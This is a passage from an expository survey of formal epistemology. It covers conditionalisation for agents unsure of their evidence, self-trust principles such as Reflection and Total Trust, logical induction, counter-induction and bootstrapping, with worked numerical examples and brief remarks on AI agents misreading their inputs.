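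The width of that range depends on the agent's other credences. In the case of the light, suppose the agent is as likely to mistake learning "green" for learning nothing as it is to make the reverse mistake. Both rules give p a credence of 0.8 when the agent takes itself to have learned "green", so they differ only when it takes itself to have learned nothing. Conditionalising then leaves the credence at 0.5, with an expected score of 0.25. The variant lowers the credence to 0.2, with an expected score of 0.16 if the agent has identified its evidence correctly and 0.52 if it hasn't. The variant is better as long as the agent is more than 75% confident of identifying its evidence correctly. At 90%, the overall expected scores are 0.223 for conditionalising and 0.196 for the variant.

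Schultheis claims only that the variant beats conditionalising, not that it is the best rule. At 90%, Gallow's rule gives p credences of 0.74 and 0.26, for an expected score of 0.192. Schultheis objects that such a rule requires the agent to identify which evidence it has responded to, and that externalists should think the agent can be wrong about that too. This objection is serious for an agent that tries to work out what it responded to and then calculates its credences. It seems less serious for the person in Gallow's room, whose credences change when he presses a button, whether or not he knows which one he pressed.

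Zendejas Medina argues in *Just as Planned* that externalists can keep conditionalisation. On this view, arguments to the contrary rest on a mistake about how an agent's plans must fit together, and correcting it yields two new arguments for conditionalising that allow an agent to be uncertain about its evidence.

### Planning for one's own mistakes

Isaacs and Russell (2022), in *Updating Without Evidence*, let an agent plan to follow any rule, even one of being certain of every truth. They judge a plan by the credences the agent would actually have if it adopted the plan, including when it fails to carry the plan out.

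In their version of the unmarked clock, the pointer has twelve equally likely positions. An agent that looks at it guesses the right position a third of the time, and is otherwise equally likely to be one step too early or one step too late. Its evidence is that the pointer is at one of three positions, which are the actual one and its two neighbours. Each position gives a different set of three, so an agent that knew which set it had learned could work out where the pointer was. Metaconditionalising would therefore make the agent certain of the exact position. *Following* that rule would be perfectly accurate, but an agent that *plans* to follow it will be certain of the wrong position two-thirds of the time. Its expected Brier score, summed over all twelve positions, is 1.33, compared with 0.92 for ignoring the clock (lower is better). The best plan is to divide its credence equally among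 the position it guesses and the two neighbours, which scores 0.67. An agent that plans to conditionalise on its evidence will do this, so here accuracy favours conditionalisation after all.

Isaacs and Russell's next example gives a different result. Someone waiting in a café for an old friend always recognises the friend, but half the time mistakes a similar-looking stranger for the friend. The light case is similar if the agent always recognises green but responds to half of the red lights as though it had learned "green". The four plans below perform quite differently with these errors than without them.

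| Planned credence in p | Expected score with no mistakes | Expected score if it takes half of red lights for green |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the light: 0.5 for green, 0.5 for red | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Conditionalise: 0.8 for green, 0.5 for red | 0.205 | 0.2725 |
| Metaconditionalise: 0.8 for green, 0.2 for red | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Allow for mistakes: 0.6 for green, 0.2 for red | 0.18 | 0.22 |

An agent that makes these mistakes and plans to conditionalise would do better to ignore the light. The best plan depends on how often the agent's responses are right. The agent responds as though the light were green three-quarters of the time, and the light really is green in two-thirds of those cases, so the best credence in p is then 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.6. When the agent responds as though the light were red, it is always right, so the best credence is 0.2.

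Oddly, this plan makes the agent less confident of the light's colour when it is green, even though the agent can reliably recognise green but not red. It should plan to have a credence of only 2/3 in green when the light is green, and to be certain of red when the light is red. Conditionalising on a proposition about the light's colour would not produce the 2/3, since it would leave the agent either certain or at 0.5.

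Isaacs and Russell prove that conditionalising on a partition is the best plan exactly when two conditions hold. The agent must never mistake a state in one cell for a state in another, and its chance of making any particular guess must be the same in every state within a cell. The proof assumes that the agent always adopts credences it planned for some state, even if that state is the wrong one, and that its mistakes don't depend on which rule it has adopted.

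Some agents end up with credences they never planned to have. In another of Isaacs and Russell's examples, a woman's brother has applied to a music school that admits about 90% of applicants like him who win a certain competition. She cares so much about the result that she can't always hold the credence she aims for. If she aims for 0.8 or more, she becomes certain that he will get in, and if she aims for anything between 0.2 and 0.8, she ends up at 0.5. Suppose he wins the competition. Certainty has an expected Brier score of 0.1 and a credence of 0.5 scores 0.25, so on the Brier score she should let herself become certain. On the logarithmic score, she should aim for the middle, because certainty carries a 10% chance of an infinite penalty. In the clock and café examples, the same plan is best on every strictly proper measure, but here the best plan depends on which measure is used.

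### Systems that misread their inputs

Isaacs and Russell compare their question to designing a robot from parts with known limitations, a comparison that applies quite directly to an AI agent. The agent might overlook a line in a long log, or confuse a failed search with one that found nothing. It might also read everything correctly and then misapply its procedure, as Filbry and colleagues' reasoning models sometimes did. In either case, the theorem for conditionalisation no longer applies to the agent.

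Designers can prevent some of these problems. If a monitoring tool returned "no fault found" instead of an empty result, its possible outputs would form a partition, and a missing message would mean that something had gone wrong. But the agent could still overlook the message or respond to it as though it were a different one.

The best plan for an agent that makes such errors depends on which errors it makes as well as how many. An agent that takes half of red lights for green is wrong a quarter of the time, and should plan on credences of 0.6 and 0.2 in p. One that misreads a quarter of lights of each colour is wrong equally often, but should plan on 0.65 and 0.35. Designers should test the system on known inputs to find out how often it mistakes each kind of input for each other kind, since language models are imperfect at reporting their own states. If changing the system's instructions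 also changes how it classifies inputs, designers will have to repeat the tests after each change.

An agent that uses the wrong error rates will also misjudge its own accuracy. Suppose it believes that it reads the light perfectly, but it mistakes half of red lights for green. It will plan to use probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and expect an average score of 0.16, but its actual average will be 0.25, the same as if it had never looked at the light.

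## Self-trust for agents uncertain of their own credences

An agent that might misread its evidence or misapply its rule cannot be sure its credences are the ones it should have. Whether it can still consistently treat them as a guide depends on what trusting them requires.

### Reflection

In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed *Reflection*, a principle that constrains an agent's current credence conditional on each possible later credence. For example, conditional on its credence tomorrow that it will rain being 0.9, its credence today that it will rain should also be 0.9. An agent that is certain it will conditionalise on a partition satisfies Reflection. Reflection implies the martingale property, but the converse fails because the martingale property constrains only the average of the later credences.

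Reflection can also apply to the credence that is rational *now*, meaning the one the agent's present evidence supports. It then requires an agent that supposes the rational credence in rain is 0.7 to have credence 0.7 in rain on that supposition. This seems obvious, but it leaves no room for uncertainty about what is rational. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two possible worlds, a and b. The rational credence that a is actual is 0.7 in a and 0.4 in b. An agent that supposes the rational credence is 0.7 can work out that a is actual, so its credence in a on that supposition must be 1, but Reflection requires it to be 0.7. The same conflict arises whenever the rational credences leave open that some other credences are the rational ones.

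A much weaker principle has the same effect. It forbids an agent to keep a credence that the agent thinks might be too low and is certain isn't too high. Suppose an agent with credence 0.5 is certain that the rational credence is either 0.5 or 0.6. The agent seemingly should raise its credence a little, but that would be a mistake if 0.5 is the rational credence. Any finite range of candidates has a lowest member, and an agent for which that member is rational would have to think that a still lower credence might be rational. In *Be modest*, Dorst (2021) proves that anyone who satisfies this principle and is certain of it must also be certain that anyone with rational credences is certain those credences are rational. He concludes that the principle is arguably false. An agent may reasonably keep a credence of 0.6 while thinking that it is not too high and may be too low.

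These writers call an agent's credences *modest* if the agent leaves open that they are not the rational ones. Modesty in this sense is unrelated to immodesty in Lewis's sense. An agent with credence 0.7 in rain expects 0.7 to be more accurate than any other number on a strictly proper measure, even if it doubts that its evidence supports exactly 0.7. "Self-doubting" is a less confusing word for modest credences.

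### The unmarked clock

Adam Elga's 2013 response to the problem starts from the fact that learning which credence is rational is itself new evidence. Dorst (2016), in *Evidence*, gives the example of three engineers who have the same evidence about whether a plane is safe but have credences of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The middle engineer leaned towards a lower figure but moved up to 0.7 out of respect for the colleague at 0.9. If she now learns that 0.7 was the rational response, she also learns that this colleague was wrong, so she should drop to 0.6.

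Elga's *New Reflection* allows an agent to be uncertain whether its own credences are rational. Supposing that certain credences are the rational ones, the agent should adopt the credences that someone who started with them would have after learning that they are rational. Elga applied this principle to Timothy Williamson's unmarked clock. Dorst's version of the clock has twelve positions, but four are enough here. The pointer is equally likely to be at 1, 2, 3 or 4, arranged in a circle, and a glimpse rules out only the position opposite the true one. If the pointer is at 2, the evidence supports a credence of 1/3 in each of 1, 2 and 3. Each position supports different credences, so an agent with these credences is only 1/3 confident that they are the rational ones. New Reflection permits this because, supposing that these credences are rational, the pointer must be at 2, and an agent who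 held them and learned that they were rational would also become certain of 2.

Dorst accepts New Reflection but argues that it is too weak, because it allows evidence that systematically misleads. In the clock example, if the pointer is at 2, the agent should have credence 2/3 that the position is odd, since two of the three positions left open by the glimpse are odd. If the pointer is at 1, the positions left open are 4, 1 and 2, so the credence should be 1/3. The rational credence therefore favours "odd" exactly when the position is even. An agent that had to bet on odd or even using these credences would lose every time, and it could work this out before looking. Its Brier score for "odd" would always be 0.44, compared with 0.25 if it ignored the clock. New Reflection does not rule this out, and neither does the martingale property, since before the glimpse the agent expects its later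 credence in "odd" to average 0.5, which is already its credence. Van Fraassen's Reflection does rule it out, because it requires the agent to have credence 2/3 in "odd" on the supposition that its later credence will be 2/3. On that supposition, the agent can work out that the position is even, so its credence in "odd" is 0.

Dorst takes the puzzle to show that this description of the evidence is wrong. The puzzle arises only if the pointer's true position fixes the agent's credences exactly, even though the agent cannot tell what that position is. It does not arise in Isaacs and Russell's version of the clock, where the agent guesses a position and may be off by one step. An agent that guesses an odd position has credence 1/3 that the position is odd, and a third of such guesses are made when the pointer is at an odd position.

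### Trust and Total Trust

Dorst's alternative is *Trust*. In its simplest form, it requires the agent's credence in a proposition to be at least t, given that the rational credence in it is at least t. The full version applies the same requirement to credences conditional on further information. In the example with worlds a and b, the rational credence in a is at least 0.7 only in world a, so on that supposition the agent has credence 1 in a. The example violates Reflection but satisfies Trust. The clock violates Trust because, given that the rational credence in "odd" is at least 2/3, the pointer is certainly at an even position, so the agent's credence in "odd" is 0.

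Dorst and colleagues start from a more practical idea. To defer to an expert is to prefer, for every possible decision, that the expert's credences settle it rather than one's own. The "expert" can be another person, the agent's later credences, or whatever credences its present evidence supports. Dorst had conjectured that Trust was equivalent to this, but the later paper gives a counterexample and shows that a stronger principle, *Total Trust*, is equivalent. It concerns estimates of quantities such as costs or profits, where an estimate is the average of the possible values, weighted by credence:

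estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate of X is at least t, ≥ t

Suppose a component is sound, worn or cracked, and repairs would cost £0, £50 or £100 respectively. The evidence supports credence 0.8 in the component's actual state and 0.1 in each of the others. The rational estimate of the cost is then £15 if the component is sound, £50 if it is worn and £85 if it is cracked. An agent with credence 0.8 in "worn" is therefore unsure which estimate is rational. Given that the rational estimate is at least £50, the component is worn or cracked, and the agent's estimate is 8/9 × £50 + 1/9 × £100, or about £56, which is above the £50 threshold. Given that the rational estimate is at least £85, the component is cracked, and the agent's estimate is £100, which is above the £85 threshold.

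Total Trust also holds here for every other quantity. The rational estimate is always 0.7 times the true value plus 0.3 times the plain average over the three states. Suppose an agent with equal credences in the three states learns that the rational estimate is at least t. The remaining states are those with the highest true values, so their average true value is at least the overall average. The rational estimates in those states are therefore, on average, no higher than the true values. Since each estimate is at least t, the average true value in those states must be at least t as well. A slightly longer calculation gives the same result for an agent with credence 0.8 in one state. An agent can therefore doubt that its own credences are rational and still totally trust the rational credences, whatever they are.

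In Dorst and colleagues' counterexample, the expert has different credences in each of three worlds, and a bet pays 29 in the first world but loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third.

| Whose credences | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Estimate of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, if world 1 is actual | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 6.9 |
| Expert, if world 2 is actual | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
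| Expert, if world 3 is actual | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| Agent | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −0.26 |

Dorst and colleagues checked by computer that the agent satisfies Trust for every proposition. But the agent is certain that the expert's estimate of the bet is at least 0.3, while the agent's own estimate is −0.26. It therefore violates Total Trust and would not let the expert decide whether to take the bet.

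Total Trust does not require an agent's credence to equal the expert's expected credence. Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in each of two worlds, a and b. An expert would have credence 0.9 in a if a were actual, and 0.8 in b (so 0.2 in a) if b were actual. The agent expects the expert's credence in a to be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, not 0.5. But the expert is closer to the truth than the agent in both worlds, so the agent has good reason to defer. This equality, the martingale property, is therefore not necessary for this kind of trust. It is not sufficient either, because the clock satisfied it for "odd" and was still misleading.

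### Trust as expected accuracy

An agent that would let an expert make all its decisions should expect the expert's credences to be at least as accurate as its own. One of those decisions could be which credences to adopt when the reward is accuracy. If the accuracy measure is strictly proper, the expert would choose the credences it already has, and the agent would defer to that choice only if it expected them to score at least as well as its own.

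Whether the converse holds depends on which accuracy measures are considered. Benjamin Levinstein proved in 2019 that the simplest form of Trust is equivalent to expecting the expert's credences to be at least as accurate as the agent's own on every measure in the usual class, whose members are continuous, strictly proper and additive, and favour credences closer to the truth. These measures score only credences in propositions, so they do not reflect the agent's disagreement with the expert over the bet. Dorst and colleagues therefore also score estimates of quantities. With this wider class, expecting the expert to be at least as accurate on every measure is equivalent to Total Trust.

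A favourable result on one accuracy measure is not enough to justify deferring to the expert. Across the three worlds in the table, the agent expects a Brier score of 0.58 for its own credences and 0.23 for the expert's, where lower is more accurate. It still has good reason to make its own decision about the bet.

*A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (Molinari 2023) extends the result from single quantities to whole credence functions. It uses a family of inaccuracy measures devised by Jason Konek, which resemble the losses in Gibbard's ticket example. Suppose an agent accepts a gamble whenever its credence function gives the gamble a non-negative expected payoff. The credence function's inaccuracy is the total, over all possible gambles, of the agent's losses on gambles it accepts and missed gains on gambles it rejects. Different weightings of the gambles give different measures.

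An agent can compare itself with an expert on such a measure by considering only the gambles on which they would decide differently. If it totally trusts the expert, it expects the expert's decisions on those gambles to be at least as good as its own. If it distrusts the expert about even one gamble, it also distrusts the expert about all sufficiently similar gambles, so it expects the expert to be less accurate than itself on any measure that gives those gambles enough weight. An agent therefore totally trusts an expert if and only if it expects the expert to be at least as accurate as itself on every measure in the family.

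### Whether an ideal agent may doubt itself

These results allow self-doubt, but they don't show that a rule chosen for its accuracy would ever lead to it. Carr (2019) argues in *A modesty proposal* that accuracy-first epistemology seems to forbid an ideal agent from doubting its own rationality, even when it receives misleading evidence that it has malfunctioned. She assumes that an ideal agent knows how to measure accuracy and which decision rule to apply. If it is also certain of everything that follows from this, it can deduce which priors and updating rules are rational. It might still be uncertain what its evidence is, but Schoenfield's theorem appears to rule that out as well.

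Carr traces this last difficulty to an inconsistency in how Greaves and Wallace set up the agent's choice. They assess credences even in worlds where the agent doesn't hold them, but in each world they consider only the evidence the agent would receive there. Carr proposes treating evidence the same way as credences, by considering every pairing of a world with a body of evidence that is true in it. On the four-position clock, an agent responding to the evidence "1, 2 or 3" would then consider that evidence paired with each of the three positions. If it gives the pairs equal credence, its most accurate response is to have credence 1/3 in each position. It remains unsure what its evidence is, as the usual description of the clock requires.

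One difficulty is that, as the clock is described, nobody receives the evidence "1, 2 or 3" when the pointer is at 1, and Carr accepts that the pairs still need a philosophical interpretation. Her framework permits doubt about one's evidence without requiring it, and she suspects that the accuracy approach may be unable to accommodate doubt about priors and updating rules. The credences of 1/3 that her framework permits also mislead the agent about "odd". An accuracy argument can therefore allow self-doubt without showing that the self-doubting credences deserve trust.

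### Agents that cannot work everything out

The theorems about Total Trust assume that the agent has coherent credences, and therefore that it knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. A real agent may be unsure what it ought to believe because it hasn't finished calculating. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that such an agent could use to assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them as it computes more.

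Garrabrant and colleagues treat the agent's credences as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a credence of 0.6 is a price of 60 cents. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved statements. Each day, traders see the prices and place orders. Each trader is a computer program whose running time is polynomial in the number of days. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. An agent whose prices no such trader can exploit is a *logical inductor*, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable one exists.

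This condition leads to much sensible reasoning. Suppose an efficient program generates an endless list of true theorems, and the market keeps pricing each new one at 60 cents. A trader could buy a share in each, wait for the proofs and gain 40 cents per share. The price of new theorems on the list must therefore approach $1, even if their proofs arrive much later. Where no efficient program can find a pattern, prices follow frequencies. If the distant digits of π are hard to predict, a logical inductor eventually assigns a probability of about 10% to a particular distant digit being 7.

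A logical inductor also forms beliefs about its own future prices. Its price for a statement today comes to match the price it expects later, which is a version of the martingale property. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the theory, points out that this property is not enough for trust. An agent with credence 0.5 in a statement might be certain that it will later reject the statement if it is true and accept it if it is false. Its expected later credence would still be 0.5, as with "odd" on the clock.

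They therefore want something closer to Trust: conditional on its later credence in a statement being above p, the agent's present credence in that statement should be at least p. The corresponding principle for proof is that whatever the agent proves is true. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no sufficiently strong and consistent system can prove this about itself in general. Replacing proof with high credence avoids that obstacle, but another form of self-reference still causes a problem. For example, a statement might be true exactly when the agent's later credence in it is below 0.8. Conditional on the later credence being above 0.8, the statement is false, so the agent's present credence in it should be close to 0 instead of at least 0.8.

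The self-trust theorem avoids this by using a continuous threshold. Instead of asking whether the later credence is above p, it uses a weight that is 0 up to p and rises steadily to 1 over a short interval above it. The theorem is that

expected value of (truth value × weight) ≥ p × expected value of the weight

apart from a shortfall that shrinks to zero as the days pass. The truth value is 1 or 0, and the expectations are the agent's present ones. For the statement about its own credence, a logical inductor's price converges on 0.8. Over an interval of fixed width, the weight is then close to 0 whether the price falls just above or just below 0.8, so the inequality demands almost nothing.

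Traders have to respond continuously to prices for a similar reason. The self-referring share pays $1 if its price is below 80 cents and nothing otherwise. A trader with a sharp threshold could buy the share below 80 cents and sell it at any other price, making at least 20 cents every day whatever the prices were. A trader that must adjust its orders gradually as the price changes will neither buy nor sell at some price near 80 cents, so the market can settle there.

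The theorem holds only in the limit because a trader must make unlimited gains to count as exploiting a logical inductor. If the inductor distrusted its later credences for the first million days, traders could gain only a limited amount from the mistake, so the definition allows it. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds on how quickly these properties emerge are poor. The algorithm also uses its resources inefficiently and does not choose which questions to work on. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about a particular calculation that an agent must finish within a few hours.

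An agent that is limited and unsure of itself can thus trust itself consistently, but consistency isn't enough for it to deserve that trust. Suppose the gauge used to inspect components has its labels for "sound" and "cracked" reversed, and the agent doesn't know. By its own credences, the agent satisfies Total Trust and expects a Brier score of 0.06 over the three states, but it scores 1.46 on every cracked component. A logical inductor similarly depends on its theorem prover, whose axioms can be consistent but false of the world. Whether these agents deserve their own trust depends on the gauge being labelled correctly and the axioms being true, which neither theorem assumes.

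## Why unreliable rules also recommend themselves

Lewis illustrated the danger of relying on immodesty with an example from the philosopher Stephen Barker. A crystal-gazer is asked whether her method is reliable, and she says she checked by looking into her crystal ball, which said yes. Lewis concluded that immodesty is "too easy to come by" to be a good reason for trusting a method. But he still held that any immodest method deserves more trust than any method that isn't immodest. The component example shows that this claim overrates immodest methods if the rules that deserve trust are the accurate ones.

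### A wrong figure among the agent's beliefs

The agent believes that 30% of components are faulty, and that the test comes out positive for 80% of faulty components and 10% of sound ones. Suppose the first two figures are right, but the test actually comes out positive for 50% of sound components. The agent's rule still gives a credence of 0.774 that a component is faulty after a positive result and 0.087 after a negative one. Each case gets the same score as before, and only the frequency of the cases changes.

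| Component and result | Agent's credence in this case | Actual share of components | Brier score of the agent's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, positive | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.051 |
| Sound, positive | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.599 |
| Faulty, negative | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.834 |
| Sound, negative | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.008 |

Weighting the scores by the agent's credences gives the expected inaccuracy of 0.109. Weighting them by the actual shares gives

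0.24 × 0.051 + 0.35 × 0.599 + 0.06 × 0.834 + 0.35 × 0.008 = 0.275

Most of the increase comes from sound components that test positive, which are five times as common as the agent believes. An agent that ignored the test and stayed at 0.3 would have an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, however accurate the test was.

Suppose a second agent has the same mistaken beliefs about the test but ignores the result. Judged by its own beliefs, it should conditionalise, so its rule is not immodest. The second agent is still more accurate than the first, whose rule is immodest.

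With the correct figures, the best credence in a fault is 0.24/0.59 = 0.407 after a positive result and 0.06/0.41 = 0.146 after a negative one. Using these credences gives an average score of 0.194. If the first agent were offered this better rule, it would calculate a score of 0.153, worse than the 0.109 it expects from its own rule, and reject the offer. Smaller errors do less harm. The agent's rule beats ignoring the test as long as fewer than about 34% of sound components test positive.

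The agent might notice that 59% of components are testing positive when it expected 31%. Its conclusion depends on which beliefs it is willing to revise. Suppose it is certain that 80% of faulty components and 10% of sound ones test positive, but unsure how many components are faulty. It will then settle on a fault rate of 70%, which fits the results exactly, since 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. Starting from 0.7, it will move to 0.949 after a positive result and 0.341 after a negative one. It now expects an average score of 0.12 but averages 0.38. Learning from the evidence has made the agent less accurate, and the results no longer surprise it.

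### Reliability as a second standard

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if the agent formed it in a way that tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the agent can tell. Beddor extends this idea to credences in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*. He scores an updating rule by its average accuracy across the situations relevantly similar to the agent's own, weighting each situation equally. If those situations are 100 components in the actual proportions, 59 test positive and 24 of those are faulty, so the most reliable response to a positive result is a credence of 24/59, or about 0.407, that the component is faulty.

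Beddor proves that, when the possible evidence forms a partition, the most reliable rule is a form of conditionalisation. But that rule starts from equal credence in each of the similar situations, which may be very different from the agent's prior. An agent with a nearly correct prior will nearly match the best rule. In Beddor's example, someone who slightly overrates her eyesight moves to a credence of 0.91 when 0.9 would be best. The component agent, at 0.774, is much further off.

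Beddor thinks agents should care about both the accuracy they expect and their actual reliability. The component agent's rule meets the first standard but fails the second. The second standard gives the agent little guidance, though, because the agent would have to use its own beliefs to work out which situations are similar and what happens in them. Beddor also leaves open how to choose the similar situations. If a benevolent demon arranged the world, and all nearby possible worlds, to fit someone's absurd priors, those priors would be reliable there, but reliabilists disagree about whether that reliability would justify them.

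### The counter-inductive reasoner

One of Beddor's characters, Ira, becomes less confident that the next emerald will be green the more green emeralds he sees. His credences are coherent, and he expects his way of updating to be the most reliable one, but he is wrong about that in a world like ours.

Reasoning of this kind is called *counter-induction*. One can write down a counter-inductive rule by taking Carnap's formula for two kinds of component, with λ = 2, and swapping the counts. After n components, the credence that the next one is faulty is then

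(number sound so far + 1) / (n + 2)

These credences are coherent because any rule that assigns probabilities to the next outcome given the earlier ones determines a probability for every sequence of outcomes. Suppose 80 of the first 100 components were faulty. The counter-inductive reasoner has credence 81/102, or 0.79, that the next one will be sound, and expects that credence to score 0.16. If 80% of components continue to be faulty, its average score will be 0.51. Someone who used the formula without swapping the counts would also expect a score of 0.16, and would average 0.16 if 80% of components continued to be faulty.

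A long record of failure supports the counter-inductive rule by that rule's own standard. In the 1950s, the philosopher Max Black argued that the ordinary inductive rule can support itself by its record. If most of the As examined so far have been B, the rule is to expect the next A to be B. Using this rule has usually led to true conclusions, so, by the same rule, it will probably do so next time. Salmon replies with a parallel argument in *The Problem of Induction*. The counter-inductive rule is to expect whatever has mostly *not* happened. Using it has usually led to false conclusions, so, by the counter-inductive rule, it will probably lead to a true one next time.

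Both arguments start from the same facts, because each rule succeeds when the other fails. Someone who consistently applies the counter-inductive rule to its own record therefore becomes more confident in the rule as its failures accumulate. For the reasoner above, 0.79 is also the credence that the next prediction, "sound", will be right.

Salmon distinguishes *premise-circular* arguments, which include their conclusion among their premises, from *rule-circular* arguments, which use a rule to conclude that the same rule is good. Black's argument is rule-circular but not premise-circular. (Norton's charge of circularity concerned the choice of an accuracy measure instead.) Salmon illustrates rule-circularity with the fallacy of affirming the consequent, which infers A from "if A then B" and B: If affirming the consequent is valid, then coal is black. Coal is black. Therefore affirming the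 consequent is valid. Both premises are true, because elementary logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its second part is true, and the conclusion follows from them by the rule being defended.

One could try to escape the circle by arranging rules in levels. The University of Lisbon's *The Problem of Induction* describes a version of Black's proposal in which arguments at each level justify the rules at the level below. There is no highest level, so no rule has to justify itself. Brian Skyrms objected that a counter-inductive reasoner can do the same. The first-level counter-inductive rule has usually failed, so the second-level rule predicts that it will succeed, and a third-level rule justifies the second in the same way.

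Black would not have accepted the counter-inductive argument, because he excluded rules that we have independent reasons to reject. He also thought that self-support could only strengthen a rule already known to be fairly good, and he did not offer it as an answer to general doubts about induction. Salmon asks about a bad rule whose faults nobody has noticed. The self-supporting argument for such a rule would appear to meet Black's conditions.

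*Should We Attempt to Justify Induction?* (Salmon, 1957) gives an independent reason to reject counter-induction. If the frequency of an outcome converges to a limit, estimates that match the observed frequency will eventually come as close to that limit as one likes. Counter-inductive estimates remain inaccurate unless the limit is one half. This guarantee does not depend on the prior, so it does not depend on how either reasoner rates their own rule.

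### Checking a source against its own outputs

Jonathan Vogel's fuel gauge example (2000) shows how a source can acquire a perfect record without any real check. In Titelbaum's version in *Tell Me You Love Me*, Roxanne has no reason to think her gauge reliable or unreliable. One day it reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full. She then notes that the reading matched the contents of the tank. After many days, she has a long list of matches and no errors. She concludes that the gauge is reliable, although a broken gauge would have produced an equally perfect list.

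Philosophers call this procedure *bootstrapping*. Vogel presented it as an objection to reliabilism, because a simple reliabilist has to say that each of Roxanne's beliefs about the tank is justified if the gauge is reliable. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem arises for any theory on which a source can justify beliefs before the agent has any reason to think the source reliable.

Suppose Roxanne starts with credence 0.5 that the gauge is always right and 0.5 that it shows one of four levels at random. If she treats each match between the gauge and the tank as something she has observed, three matches raise her credence in the gauge to 0.985, and ten raise it above 0.999999. But she has observed only the readings, and her mistake is to record a conclusion drawn from them as an observation. If her brother drives the car or adds fuel unpredictably, as Titelbaum suggests, each reading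 may be just as likely from a random gauge as from a perfect one, in which case conditionalising on the readings leaves her at 0.5. A program could easily make the same mistake if it saved its conclusions to a log and later treated the log as evidence.

Titelbaum calls bootstrapping a *no-lose investigation*. Roxanne starts with no justification for believing that the gauge is reliable. She knows that her readings won't give her any reason to think it unreliable, and that if it is reliable, she will end up justified in believing so. Titelbaum argues that no correct theory of justification allows such an investigation. In his example, the King of England wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man, and orders him to describe his conquests. A jester with no conquests would have to invent convincing ones, so the King can't learn the answer from the stories, even if they are all true.

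For an agent that conditionalises on a partition, the martingale property rules out such investigations. If no possible result would lower its credence, no result can raise it, because the expected value of its later credence must equal its present credence. The component agent's comparison of its rule with rivals is even less of a test than Roxanne's. On a strictly proper measure, the comparison favours conditionalisation whatever figures the agent believes, so a favourable result is no evidence that the figures are right.

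Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, compares Roxanne with Raymond, who is visiting an island of knights, knaves and fools. Knights answer every question correctly, knaves answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. Raymond asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?", hears "yes" and believes him. The answer is very weak evidence, because a knave would also have said yes. If Raymond began with credence 1/3 in each possibility, he should now have credence 0.4 that the stranger is a knight and 0.4 that he is a knave.

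Barnett argues, with some qualifications, that the subject of Raymond's question makes no special difference. Raymond had no reason to believe the stranger about anything, so he would have been as wrong to believe the stranger's directions to the harbour as to believe what the stranger said about himself. If Barnett is right, an agent with no reason to think its test reliable cannot solve the problem by disregarding what the test indicates about itself. It should also doubt what the test indicates about components.

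### Circularity that nobody can avoid

Barnett's explanation assumes that an agent needs some reason to think a source reliable before trusting it. James Van Cleve argued in 2003 that any theory strict enough to prevent bootstrapping will lead to scepticism, because the agent has to get that reason from somewhere. Roxanne can check the gauge with a dipstick, but then she relies on her eyes. If she checks her eyes with other people's reports, she relies on her hearing.

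William Alston argued in the 1980s that nobody can show that sense perception is reliable without relying on sense perception. He thought an argument that relies on perception could still justify the conclusion that perception is reliable. On his view, if perception is reliable, the beliefs it produces are justified, and one can use them as premises without first showing that it is reliable.

Paul Boghossian defended rule-circular arguments for the basic rules of logic. Someone who was never willing to infer B from "if A then B" and A would not understand the word "if". Boghossian concluded that people are entitled to use this rule without having argued for it, even in an argument for its own validity. The appeal to meaning is supposed to exclude bad rules such as those for "tonk", a word invented by the logician Arthur Prior. One rule lets us infer "A tonk B" from A, and the other lets us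 infer B from "A tonk B". With both rules, we can prove anything from anything, including the rules' own validity. Boghossian answers that "tonk" has no meaning, so no one has to accept its rules in order to understand it.

Both defences separate good rules from bad ones, but neither uses the circular arguments to do so. Alston separates them by whether the source is in fact reliable, which is what the agent wanted to find out. Boghossian separates them by whether accepting the rule is part of understanding a word. This test may work for "if", but it is much harder to apply to predictions. The meaning of "faulty" doesn't determine how many sound components will test positive, and the counter-inductive reasoner seems to understand "most" and "next" well.

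The component agent has less excuse than someone defending perception or logic, because its 10% figure is not a basic rule. Somebody could test a hundred components, take them apart to see which are sound, and count the positive results among the sound ones. The agent would still need some rule to interpret the count, but it would no longer be using the 10% figure to assess itself.

### Rating one's own standards above other rational ones

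Many reasonable rules may remain even after we exclude counter-induction. The inspectors who used Carnap's formula with λ = 1 and λ = 10 both learned from experience, but from the same five components they reached credences of 0.75 and 0.6 in a fault. Someone who accepts *permissivism*, the view that the same evidence can allow more than one rational response, can call both inspectors rational. Each inspector still expects her own credence to be more accurate than the other's.

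In *Immoderately rational*, Horowitz approaches this problem by asking why rationality is worth having. She imagines a pamphlet offering epistemic rationality as a birthday present for a younger brother. *How permissive is rationality?* (2021) treats her question as a test of theories of rationality, since a good theory should explain why the gift is valuable. Horowitz argues that a theory can do this if it allows only one response to the evidence or almost any response, but not if it falls in between.

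Immodesty helps explain the difficulty for moderate theories. Suppose the evidence allows any credence from 0.3 to 0.7, and the older sibling's credence is 0.7. On the Brier score, she expects 0.72 to do 0.0004 worse than her own credence and 0.5 to do 0.04 worse. If she wants her brother to be accurate, she should prefer to give him the irrational 0.72 over the rational 0.5. How close a credence is to her own seems to matter more to her than whether it is rational.

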